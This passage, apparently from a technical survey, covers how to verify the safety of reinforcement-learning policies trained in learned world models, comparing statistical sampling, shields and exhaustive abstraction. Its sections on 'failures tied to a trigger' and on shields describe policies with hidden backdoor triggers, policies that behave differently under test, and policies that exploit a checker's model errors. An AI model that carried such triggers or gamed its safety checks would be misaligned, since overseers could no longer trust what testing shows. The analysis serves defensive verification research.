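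Runs from the real environment give limits that hold there without model error, but few people would want to try every dangerous action in it. If the runs come from a world model, a guarantee over all policies requires the model to be accurate in every state that any policy can reach. The weaker condition that suffices for a single policy is not enough, because the maximum may come from a policy that goes straight to states the current policy rarely visits. Training data are also scarcest in those states, because the policies that generated the data avoided them.

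The table is useless for DreamerV3 because the model's states practically never repeat. Nearly every count is 1, so the limits on the failure probability stay at 0 and 1 however long the program runs. The counts can accumulate only if the analyst groups similar states into cells. The ranges in the interval MDP then have to cover the differences between the states in a cell as well as the sampling error, as Kueffner and colleagues note for continuous systems.

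## Policies selected or designed to pass the check

Since no method gives a useful guarantee over all policies for a model like DreamerV3, the analyst must rely on the guarantee for a single policy. That guarantee assumes that the developer fixes the policy before the runs begin, that the runs come from the same distribution of situations the policy will meet in use, and that the policy responds to a situation the same way in testing as in use. The statistics can't confirm these assumptions. They are reasonable for a policy written without reference to the test, but they can fail badly when an optimiser, or a person with something to hide, produces a policy to pass the test.

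### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 policies for 3,000 runs each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each policy has a probability of $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$ of completing its runs without a failure, so about five of them will do so. The zero-failure bound then puts the failure rate of each of those five below 0.0998% at 95% confidence, which is wrong for all five, but only slightly. The error grows with the number of candidates. Among a million policies that each fail in 0.4% of runs, about six would complete the test without a failure and receive the same bound of about 0.1%.

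As in lightweight strategy sampling, the remedy is a smaller allowed error for each of the $M$ intervals. By the union bound, which adds up the separate chances of a wrong interval, $\delta/M$ each is enough, and Okamoto's bound becomes

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 18,445 runs per policy and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 for one policy and about 0.022 for a million. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 for a million policies takes 87,522 runs each, less than five times as many, because the required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of $M$. For the 100 policies above, the correction raises the zero-failure bound from 0.1% to 0.25%.

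This works for a known list of policies, but a training algorithm generates candidates as it runs. If it scores them all on the same random seeds and uses the scores to decide what to try next, it can fit the policy to those seeds. The union bound then has to cover every policy the search could have produced. Even a tiny network with 1,088 parameters of 32 bits each has $2^{34816}$ possible settings, for which the formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.81$. Drawing new seeds for each candidate avoids the problem, because each policy is then fixed before its own runs and $M$ counts only the policies tested.

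The inflation is usually much smaller than this worst case, but it can still matter. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy for a video game with ten heroes and scored it on the same 60 games after every update. The policy that looked best early in the project won 45% of those games but only 34% of 300 games that had not been used for any decision.

The simplest repair is to freeze the chosen policy and test it on fresh runs. An ordinary interval from those runs is valid, however many candidates the laboratory considered before. But if the laboratory goes back to training whenever the fresh check fails, the check becomes another round of selection. A policy with a failure rate of one in a thousand would pass a 3,000-run check after about 20 attempts on average. The laboratory therefore has to divide the allowed error among the attempts, as it would among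 repeated looks at one growing sample.

### Training inside the model that does the checking

Fresh runs in the world model used to train the policy measure $p_{\text{model}}$ correctly, but they can't close the gap between $p_{\text{model}}$ and $p_{\text{real}}$. That gap depends on the policy, and training favours policies that the model's errors make look better than they are. Researchers call this model exploitation.

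*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave the classic demonstration, using a version of Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a recurrent network to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. They then used an evolutionary search to tune a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside that network, and tested the controller in the real game.

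They varied one setting, the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each predicted state. The table gives average scores with standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
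| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

If the property to check is "survive 750 steps", the averages and standard deviations at the lowest temperature alone imply that the controller satisfied it in about 99% or more of the imagined runs and in about 1% or fewer of the real ones. Sampling inside the model would have certified a controller that did no better than random play in the real environment.

That row is not a clear case of exploitation, though, because at a temperature of 0.10 the imagined monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn from. Better evidence comes from early experiments, in which the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the model's hidden state, which made such tricks easier to find.

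Raising the temperature made the model's errors harder to exploit, and the controller got its best score in the real game at a temperature of 1.15. At that setting, the model was harder than the real game, so it underestimated the controller's score. Extra randomness can therefore make a model less accurate for measurement even when it improves training. Choosing the temperature also required playing the real game.

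### How general the problem is

Exploitation doesn't require a badly trained model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes this precise by comparing policies in pairs. Let $J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the model and in reality, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls the model exploitable if there are two policies with

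$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) > J_{\text{model}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') > J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

For finite MDPs, the paper proves that such a pair exists in any policy set that includes all small adjustments of some policy, unless the policies rank the same in the model as in reality or all score equally in one of the two. The idea is that if a small adjustment raises the score in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after it form the pair. If no policy in the set has such an adjustment, the two rankings are identical. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies doesn't rule out such pairs.

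The theorem doesn't show that an optimiser will find the pair, or that the reversal is large enough to matter. A second theorem limits its size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model error is at most $\alpha$ for every state and action, no two policies can swap places by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}.$$

The left side acts as a horizon. For 30 steps and the 2023 shield's $\alpha$ of 0.003, $\varepsilon$ is 2.7 out of a possible 30, and the paper's exact formula lowers it to 2.4. This limit covers every policy, so optimisation can't break it, but it depends on the every-state condition, which nobody can check for a neural world model.

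Kieto's experiments show how a policy can fail without such a condition. The world model covered 206 units, and the policy trained in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps against the game's built-in opponent. In two training runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 real wins in 60 games and then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. In the run that Kieto analysed, nothing measured inside the model tracked the drop. The correlation with real wins was 0.23 for imagined reward and 0.16 for imagined deaths, compared with 0.84 for kills in the real game. The policy was learning to avoid fights because the model's rewards for safe play were too high.

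The model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on the recorded games it was trained on, but 1.79 times the actual number on the final policy's own games. A check on held-out recordings would have missed this error, because the recordings came from other players.

Some models are wrong about failure even before anyone optimises against them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful robot demonstrations, replayed the altered actions in a simulator and recorded which ones failed. A world model fine-tuned on the standard data misclassified about 80% of 484 such failures as successes, and about 31% of 1,196 successes as failures. An analyst who scored runs that way would estimate a failure rate of about 20% for a policy that always failed on cases like these, and about 31% for one that always succeeded.

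Some studies do not find exploitation. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all planners overestimated the reward of their plans, but by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 at the shortest horizon. Combining sampling with a gradient-based optimiser showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated task over 30 test episodes, and attributes their small size to a short horizon and to replanning at every step. Errors have little time to build up when each new plan starts from a real observation. These results are encouraging for short look-ahead, but they concern average rewards rather than rare failures.

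### Remedies and their price

The best-supported remedy is to collect real data from the new policy and retrain the model on it. Kieto did this continuously and also penalised the policy for moving away from an "anchor", the version with the best record in real games so far. A candidate replaced the anchor only after winning clearly more games on separate seeds. With both measures, training no longer collapsed, and the final policy won 70.2% of 600 held-out games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the game's built-in opponent also wins none from that side when it plays itself. With the training recipe held fixed, retraining the model accounted for about nine percentage points of the win rate.

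The whole process used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. By Okamoto's bound, that many games would be enough to estimate a single fixed policy's win rate to within 0.7 percentage points without a world model.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) needed less real data for robot arms. It started some of the imagined runs near states where the current policy tends to fail, so that errors had fewer steps in which to accumulate, and retrained the world model once on runs from the improved policy. On one physical arm, the average success rate over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for a method that used a world model without these precautions. On a second arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. Each average covers only 90 trials, but the first gain is too large to be due to chance. These gains are in training, but an analyst would have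 to reweight the runs started near failures before using them to estimate $p$, as with any runs whose starting states are hand-picked.

Xu and colleagues found that how well their model distinguished success from failure depended on the kind of failures in its training data. Retraining it on altered demonstrations with verified outcomes cut the share of failures rated as successes from about 80% to between 30% and 43%. With the number of failures held equal, training on altered demonstrations separated successes from failures by 0.124 on the model's value scale, compared with 0.014 for training on failures from the policy's own runs. This is probably because an altered demonstration shows two outcomes from the same starting point. However, in the model they report in most detail, the share of successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

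People can also point out errors directly. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trains the model on choices of the more physically realistic of two imagined trajectories. The pairs come from places where several copies of the model disagree. In a small maze, 1,600 choices raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. A program that knew the true maze made the choices, and learning a model from scratch this way took about a million of them. A person can easily see that an agent has walked through a wall, but not that a button repeats 22% of the time instead of 25%.

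*HaWMPO* (2026) gives imagined runs less weight in training when a separate network scores them as unreliable. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), filters of this kind discard useful experience if the threshold is too strict and admit states that the model can't predict if it is too loose. In a safety check, if dangerous runs are also the ones the model predicts badly, discarding them lowers the measured failure rate without making the policy safer.

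All these remedies leave some model error that the next round of training can exploit. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) therefore proposes optimising a policy in the model with a fixed optimiser and budget, then evaluating that policy in the real environment or a trusted simulator. This measures how reliable the model remains when a policy is optimised against it, which cannot be inferred from its accuracy on other policies.

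### Failures tied to a trigger

Imagine a policy that behaves perfectly unless its input contains one particular pattern of 128 bits, in which case it is certain to fail. If each test run shows the policy one random pattern, the chance that the trigger appears anywhere in $10^{12}$ runs is

$$\frac{10^{12}}{2^{128}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-27}.$$

If a trillion runs with random patterns produce no failures, the failure rate for random patterns is below $3 \times 10^{-12}$ at 95% confidence. But anyone who knows the pattern that triggers the failure can show it to the policy and make it fail every time. As with the combination lock, an almost correct pattern has the same effect as any other wrong one, so importance splitting has no intermediate levels to use.

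The false premise here is that testing and use follow the same distribution. Small departures from it do limited damage. If no situation is more than $c$ times as likely in use as in testing, then

$$p_{\text{use}} \le c\, p_{\text{test}},$$

so a policy that meets fog up to twice as often as in its tests can at most double its failure rate. If the trigger appears in one run in a thousand in use, $c$ is about $3 \times 10^{35}$, and the bound is useless.

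Testing in a world model may remove even the tiny chance of seeing the trigger, since a pattern absent from the training data is unlikely to occur in a rollout. But a policy that reads only the latent state can't react to a pattern that the encoder discards.

Hidden triggers can be computationally hard to detect, even with full access to the policy. A policy may also behave differently when it detects a test, and repeating the test would then measure only its behaviour under test.

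### Whether a proof would help

Exhaustive analysis solves the selection problem because a proof does not depend on chance. It is as valid for a policy picked from a million as for the only candidate. A sound abstraction that covers every input includes the trigger, so it could never certify the 128-bit policy as safe.

Exhaustive abstraction may not expose that policy either. Merging inputs into cells puts the trigger in the same cell as a vast number of harmless patterns. If the bounds for that cell are loose, the result is "unknown", as it may well be for a harmless policy.

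A policy can also exploit a proof about a world model. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), current estimates of the error between an abstraction and reality often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space, and these assumptions fail as the policy changes. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers that a rarely used shortcut is faster. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain none of the forklifts that drive there. An analyst could give a valid proof that the robot never collides in that model, even though the real shortcut has forklifts. Delgrange suggests that the verifier should mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected data there.

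### Checking every action instead

The strongest reply to these concerns is to use a shield instead of trusting the policy. A shield checks each action as the policy proposes it, so it might not matter how the policy was chosen or how it behaves under test. Goodall and Belardinelli's safety theorem for RECREG holds for any task policy, provided the backup policy is safe enough from the start and the checks are correct. If a trigger makes the task policy propose driving into a wall, the shield evaluates that action, followed by the backup policy, and rejects it.

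The 2023 shield lacks this property because its simulated futures continue with the task policy. A trigger that never appears in those futures does not affect the check.

Even with a correct model, a hostile policy can exploit sampling error by repeatedly proposing risky actions. Under RECREG's cutoff of five failures in 512 futures, an action with a true risk of 2%, twice the limit, passes about 5.7% of the time. A policy that proposed such an action at every step would get one accepted about every 18 steps. The check is again selecting among candidates, in this case the actions proposed by the task policy. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem for the sampled check in small environments accounts for this by adding up the chance of a wrong check over all steps, but 512 futures are too few to keep that sum small.

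The more serious attack exploits errors in the model. In Delgrange's warehouse, suppose the real chance of a collision in the shortcut is 5% per trip, even with the best braking, but the model predicts zero. A task policy that takes the shortcut once in 10,000 deliveries has a collision rate of five in a million, while one that takes it every time has a rate of 5%, which is 10,000 times higher. The shield accepts every action in both cases because the predicted risk is the same. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the theorem requires the checks to be correct and here they are not.

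A task policy trained in the same model and rewarded for speed will find this shortcut even if nobody intends an attack. The backup policy can have the same problem, because in the DreamerV3 version it learns to minimise the model's predicted cost. It may learn manoeuvres that avoid collisions only in the model, and the shield would then rely on them.

Shields of this kind have failed in robotics. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that, outside its training data, predicted that a robot would teleport away from a failure and into a safe state. The filter built on that model could miss even known failures. One defence is to run several copies of the model and treat a state as unfamiliar, and therefore unsafe, when they disagree about it. This would block the false escape if the copies disagreed there, but *When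 World Models Lie* (2026) shows that copies can agree and all be wrong.

That paper's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next real observation. It uses the recent errors to set a range of plausible deviations and evaluates each action by the worst case within that range. The filter becomes more cautious after it detects errors in the model's predictions, but it can't adjust in advance for an error without earlier signs, such as one caused by the first forklift to appear after a long stretch of accurate predictions.

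*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that an encoder can map a safe and an unsafe situation to the same latent state. The filter then has to treat them alike. For example, if a greasy object and a dry one produce the same latent state, the filter can either block lifting both or allow it for both. If it allows both, a task policy that has learned where the greasy objects are could exploit this.

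Real runs can catch some of the failures that the shield misses. After training, an analyst can freeze the task policy, backup, world model and shield, and test them together as one policy. About 3,000 real deliveries without a collision would put its collision rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, regardless of errors in the world model. A robot that always took the shortcut would almost certainly fail this test. But a robot that took the shortcut only in response to a trigger absent from the tests would pass, and the shield wouldn't flag the route.

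## Sampling compared with exhaustive abstraction, and methods that combine them

A sound abstraction of the warehouse robot would have to include the trigger that never occurred in the 3,000 deliveries. But the abstraction may be too loose to give a useful limit, or too large to build. The table compares the two guarantees for a single neural world model. Both apply only to the model, so model error must be added to either one.

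| Question | Sampling | Exhaustive abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | One start, or the average over random starts | Every start in every cell |
| Disturbances | Drawn with the model's own probabilities | All that the model allows, with bounds on their probabilities |
| Policies | The one that produced the runs | One policy, or all of them if the actions stay open |
| Chance of a wrong "safe" verdict | At most δ | None, apart from software errors |
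| Looseness of the bound | Depends on the number of runs | Depends on the size of the cells; the bound can be the whole range from 0 to 1 |
| Counterexample | A run that the model really produces | A path through cells that may match no real run |
| Recheck by a third party | New runs at the original cost | One pass over the finite model, plus a check of each cell's bounds |
| After a change to the network | New runs | New bounds for every cell |

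Suppose 1% of a robot's starting positions always lead to failure and the rest never do. Runs from random positions give a failure rate of about 1%, which is correct as an average but doesn't show that some positions always lead to failure. An abstraction divides the positions into cells and bounds the failure probability for each one, so any cell that contains a bad position has an upper bound of 1.

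Sampling gives more reliable counterexamples than abstraction, because an analyst can replay a failing run exactly, whereas an abstraction can produce false counterexamples. Suppose cell A leads only to the left edge of cell B, and only B's right edge leads to "unsafe". The abstraction then contains a path from A through B to "unsafe" that no trajectory follows. In counterexample-guided refinement, the analyst tries the path in the original system, splits the cells that made it possible and searches again.

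A third party can repeat a sampled check from published random seeds, but the developer might have tried many seeds and published a lucky set. The third party therefore has to choose its own seeds and do all the runs again. With an abstraction, the developer can publish an upper limit on the failure probability for each cell. The limits are valid if unsafe cells have the limit 1 and every other cell's limit is at least the largest possible average of the limits one step later. Testing this takes one pass over the transitions, however long the developer took to find the limits. The third party must also check each cell's transition bounds against the network, which can take longer than finding the limits did.

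### How far exhaustive checking reaches

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, built abstractions of networks that predict a system's next state, with Gaussian noise added to each prediction. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into boxes.
2. For each box and action, compute two linear functions that lie below and above the network's output at every point in the box.
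3. Evaluate both functions at the corners of the box. Because they are linear, the corners determine a region that contains every possible prediction.
4. From that region and the known noise, compute the lowest and highest probability of landing in each other box. The result is an interval MDP.
5. Find the policy with the best worst case over all probabilities within the bounds.
6. Split the boxes that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty, and repeat.

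The final bounds hold for every initial state in the region, and no step involves sampling. A two-dimensional system required about 65 seconds and 1,500 states. A five-dimensional one, with five hidden layers of 100 neurons per network, required about two hours and 15,000 states, and building the abstraction took an hour and a half of that time. The bounds were informative for a large part of the state space.

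The five-dimensional model has ten times as many states but is much coarser. If the boxes are spread evenly, 1,500 of them divide each axis of a two-dimensional space into about 39 intervals, while 15,000 divide each axis of a five-dimensional space into only about seven. Refinement helps by using small boxes only where they are needed, but even the smallest DreamerV3 network has 256 recurrent units, so its state has far more than five dimensions.

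When the states are few enough to list, no cells are needed. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) checked trained neural policies in hand-written MDPs based on simple games. Starting from the initial state, they computed the network's action probabilities in each state the policy can reach, then passed the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm. For comparison, they checked the same MDPs with the actions left open, which gives the maximum over all policies.

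| Property | States | Probability, trained policy | Time | Maximum over all policies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 496 | 0.7 | 11 s | 1.0 | 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 40,960 | 1.0 | 1,313 s | 1.0 | 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 s | 1.0 | 2.0 s |

The maximum is 1 in every row, which gives no information about the trained agent. Fixing the policy gives a more useful number for two of the three properties, but it requires querying the network in every reachable state. The solving time was negligible.

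In Crazy Climber, the policy never collides if it always takes its most probable action, but it is certain to collide eventually if it samples its actions, as it was trained to do. A developer who tests the deterministic version and deploys the sampling one would therefore be wrong about whether it collides, whichever method they used.

Gross and Spieker did not run a sampled check. One that estimated the Avoidance result to within one percentage point at 95% confidence could take 9,701 runs of up to 100 steps, or up to 970,100 calls to the network. The exhaustive method needs one call for each of 15,625 states and has no sampling error.

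### An abstraction built from data

Cameras are hard to abstract because no one can write down every image a camera might produce. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) samples this part of the system and checks the rest exhaustively. A perception component estimates the system's state, and a known controller and known dynamics determine what happens next.

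In the first experiment by Peper and colleagues, an agent has to reach a waypoint on a square field within 100 steps without hitting a barricade, and it sees the waypoint's position with random error. They divided the field into 576 tiles, recorded 200 position estimates per tile, and computed Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probabilities of the different estimates in each tile. They then worked out which tiles the agent could reach next from each combination of tile and estimate. The model checker PRISM finds the worst case in the resulting interval MDP, which has about 16,000 transitions.

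The guarantee contains two probabilities. If Δ is the failure rate that PRISM has shown to be the maximum in the interval MDP, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{data}}\Big(\Pr\nolimits_{\text{run}}(\text{success}) \ge 1-\Delta\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability concerns the agent's future runs, and the outer one concerns the data. If the data were unrepresentative, the intervals miss the true probabilities and the proof is about the wrong model.

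Peper and colleagues also sampled the same system directly, which makes this one of the few published comparisons.

| | Interval MDP | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 115,200 position estimates | 1,000 runs of up to 100 steps |
| Bounds on the success probability | 58.37% to 100% | 99.47% to 100% (99% confidence) |
| Starting positions covered | Every tile | One |

With about the same amount of data, the abstraction gives an upper bound of 41.6% on the failure rate, while sampling gives 0.53%. The abstraction took about two minutes to build, and one model then covered ten starting positions.

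The bound also depends heavily on the size of the tiles. In a separate test, the guaranteed success probability was 3.6% with tiles of side 1.0, 6.7% with 0.8, 69.5% with 0.75 and 99.98% with 0.5. The agent was the same each time, so nearly all of the apparent danger came from the coarse grid. But the main comparison also seems to use tiles of 0.5, and its bound is only 58.37%. A third table gives 69.09% from the field's corner. The paper doesn't explain these differences, so the factor of 80 is only a rough guide to how loose the method is.

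The stated confidence is also too high. Peper and colleagues divide δ among the estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. Each tile's set of intervals can be wrong with probability 5%, and the proof needs all 576 sets to be right. If the tiles' data are independent, the method guarantees this only with probability $0.95^{576}$, or about $10^{-13}$. The actual probability is surely higher because the intervals are conservative, but to restore the guarantee, they would also have to divide δ by the number of tiles. Their second experiment, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, uses 1,008 tiles with 100 samples each. By Hoeffding's formula, the correction would widen the margin there from 0.17 to 0.25.

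In the car experiment, the controller is a neural network, and the method evaluates it only at the corners of each tile, even though the network might choose a different action in the middle. Adams and colleagues can rely on corners because they evaluate linear bounds rather than the network itself. Peper and colleagues report that their abstractions covered all the real trajectories they examined, but this coverage should be proved rather than only checked on samples.

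The car's guaranteed success probability of 99.91% is also a narrow result, because it is for two states in which the car is about three or four steps from the goal and moving at close to full speed. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the method's most obvious limitation, and both of their systems have only two dimensions.

Their last step tests whether the abstraction still fits after the environment changes. They use new runs to compute the Bayesian probability that each tile's perception errors still lie within the old intervals, then take the median over all tiles. The median was between 65% and 78% for four datasets from the original environment and zero for ten from shifted environments. But the agent succeeded in at most 50.5% of runs in the shifted environments, so counting failures would also have revealed the change. They left out smaller shifts because the true status of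 those shifts was unclear. The median can also stay high when only a few tiles have changed, even if they are the ones next to the barricade.

### Searching the likely runs

Another way to avoid covering every state is to search only the likely runs and track the total probability of the rest. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) do this in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* for networks that generate a sequence one symbol at a time. Their main example is a small GPT-2 model that lists the manufacturing steps for a part.

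The search builds a tree of possible outputs. At each point, it follows every next symbol with a probability of at least 0.5% and sends the remaining probability to an "unexplored" state. It does the same with any path whose total probability falls below 0.0001 or that reaches 20 symbols without ending. If a property has probability $P_{\text{tree}}$ among the completed paths and $u$ is the unexplored probability, the network's true probability $P$ satisfies

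$$P_{\text{tree}} \;\le\; P \;\le\; P_{\text{tree}} + u.$$

This interval is certain to contain the true probability because every path in the tree is a real path with its exact probability, and the worst case counts all the remaining probability toward the property. If the interval is too wide, the program expands the branches where the most probability was left out. It can also find the most probable failing sequence by giving each step a length of $-\ln(\text{probability})$ and computing the shortest path to a failure.

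Spieker and colleagues checked 37,554 such trees on one computer. The trees were smaller when the network was more confident, averaging 934 states for a model trained on 1% of the data and 16 for one trained on 10%. The check also showed that a model with 100% accuracy on its test set assigned more than 9% of its probability to outputs that never appear if the program always picks the most likely symbol.

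DreamerV3 also draws categorical variables with known probabilities, so the same search is possible in principle. Its uniform mixing makes the search hopeless, though. In the first version, with 32 classes per variable, no class can have a probability above $0.99 + 0.01/32 \approx 0.9903$. A 30-step rollout draws 960 variables, so even the most likely rollout has a probability of at most

$$0.9903^{960} \approx 0.00009.$$

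This is below the 0.0001 cutoff, so the search would abandon every rollout before the end of step 30. It could still find early failures but could not certify that any rollout stays safe for all 30 steps. A lower cutoff would keep a few rollouts, each with a tiny share of the total.

### A small model distilled from a policy

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start with a trained policy in an unknown environment, train a small model of that environment, and measure the model's error. An encoder maps each real state to one of a few hundred or thousand discrete latent states and copies the safety labels exactly. A second, distilled policy learns to imitate the original using only the latent state. Because the small model is an ordinary finite MDP, a model checker can compute its failure probability exactly.

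The link to the environment is the transition loss $L$. For each real state that the distilled policy visits, the analyst compares two distributions over the next latent state, one from the environment and one from the small model. $L$ is the average total variation distance between them. If failures count for less the later they happen, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the failure probabilities in the environment and the small model differ on average by at most

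$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is a discounted version of the simulation lemma, with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the horizon. It requires the error to be small only on average over the states the policy visits, and the bound also holds only on average over those states. For a particular starting state, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how rarely the policy visits it.

Because an agent sees only one next state for each real state, Delgrange and colleagues replace $L$ with an upper bound that needs only one, the average of

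$$1 - \bar P(\text{observed next latent state} \mid \text{latent state, action}),$$

where $\bar P$ is the small model's probability. By their formula, about 21,900 steps are enough to measure this average to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The formula treats the steps as independent draws from the policy's long-run distribution, although successive steps of one run are correlated.

The substitute can be much larger than $L$ in a random environment. When Seaquest repeats the previous action with probability 0.25, a perfect model predicts two outcomes with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The substitute is then $1 - (0.75^2 + 0.25^2) = 0.375$, although $L$ is zero.

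Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training so that it minimises the relevant losses directly and distils policies up to ten times faster. They verified failure properties on five standard control tasks with $\gamma = 0.99$. Applying the 2021 formula to their measured losses gives the last column of the table.

| Task | Latent states | Discounted failure probability in the small model | Measured upper bound on $L$ | Resulting limit on the gap |
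|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 | 37.9 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53.4 |

All five limits are above 1, so they rule nothing out. A limit of 0.01 would require a measured loss of about 0.0001. The distilled policies matched the original ones in average score, so the small models may be far better than these limits indicate, but the guarantee doesn't establish that. It also covers only the distilled policy, so the developer would have to deploy that policy instead of the original.

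The same method could connect a small model to DreamerV3 instead of the real environment. Measuring the bound on the gap to within 0.01 takes about 215 million steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. That would be a lot of real experience, but RECREG's shield simulates as many model steps for 14,000 actions. The model checker would then prove a failure rate for the small model, and sampling would bound its distance from DreamerV3, but neither would account for the gap between DreamerV3 and the real environment. No one seems to have tried this, and DreamerV3's own randomness would inflate the measured loss, as Seaquest's does.

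### Sets and certificates tested on samples

Conformal prediction turns a batch of past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose that a world model predicts a single future position of a car at each step. With the policy and the model fixed, an analyst records $n$ real runs and scores each by its largest prediction error $R_i$. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. Therefore

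$$\Pr\left(R_{n+1} \le R_{(k)}\right) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1},$$

where $R_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ recorded scores. With 99 runs, the largest recorded error covers the next run with probability 99%.

Suppose that largest error is 40 centimetres. If the analyst can prove that every predicted trajectory stays more than 40 centimetres from the wall, the real car will hit the wall with probability at most 1%. The sample accounts for the difference between predicted and real trajectories. Spieker and colleagues note that conformal prediction needs no access to the network's internals. The proof does need that access, and it is the difficult part for a large network.

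The 99% is an average over all the batches of 99 runs the analyst might have recorded. At 95% confidence, the largest error in one particular batch of 99 covers only about 97% of future runs, and covering 99% takes 299 runs. If the car avoided the wall in all 299, those runs would be enough to bound its collision rate at 1% with the same confidence, without a world model or a proof. The error limit is more useful when the rule changes, because the same 40 centimetres apply to any other obstacle, provided the policy doesn't react to it.

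The scenario approach covers cases in which the analyst fits a set to the samples, for example the smallest box that contains the final states of $N$ runs. A box fitted to the data will always look better on those data than on new ones. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 how much better it can look. If a convex optimisation problem with $d$ adjustable numbers determines the set, the probability $V$ that a new run falls outside it satisfies

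$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

For $d = 1$ this is the zero-failure bound. For $d = 10$, reaching $\varepsilon = 1\%$ at 95% confidence takes about 1,570 runs. A box around DreamerV3's 8,192 recurrent units has 16,384 sides and needs about 1.66 million runs. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, while the number of cells in an abstraction grows exponentially. However, one must still show that the box contains no unsafe states, and with so many dimensions it will include vast regions that no run enters.

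A safety certificate replaces the set with a function $B$ that gives each state a number between 0 and 1. $B$ must equal 1 in every unsafe state and must never rise on average from one step to the next. Ville's theorem, which also underlies confidence sequences, then implies that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $B(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. A third party can test these conditions without knowing how $B$ was found.

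Sampling can test the conditions only in the states that the runs visit. If a run has probability $q$ of ever meeting a state where $B$ rises on average, the argument still works up to that point, so

$$p \;\le\; B(s_0) + q.$$

After 3,000 runs in which $B$ meets its conditions at every step, $q$ is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. But 3,000 runs without a failure limit $p$ to 0.1% as well, so a certificate tested only on samples can't improve on counting failures. Sampling is more useful while $B$ is still being trained, because it quickly finds states that break the conditions. The final check has to cover every state. Delgrange notes that current methods for learning such certificates and similar tools need an accurate model, need known and differentiable dynamics, or fail to scale to large domains.

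### What should count as a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. They place verifiers on a scale from no quantitative guarantee, through testing and probabilistic estimates, to formal proof. SMC falls between the extremes. Unlike ordinary testing, it can give a sound interval with a known chance of being wrong, but a batch of runs is not a proof that others can check.

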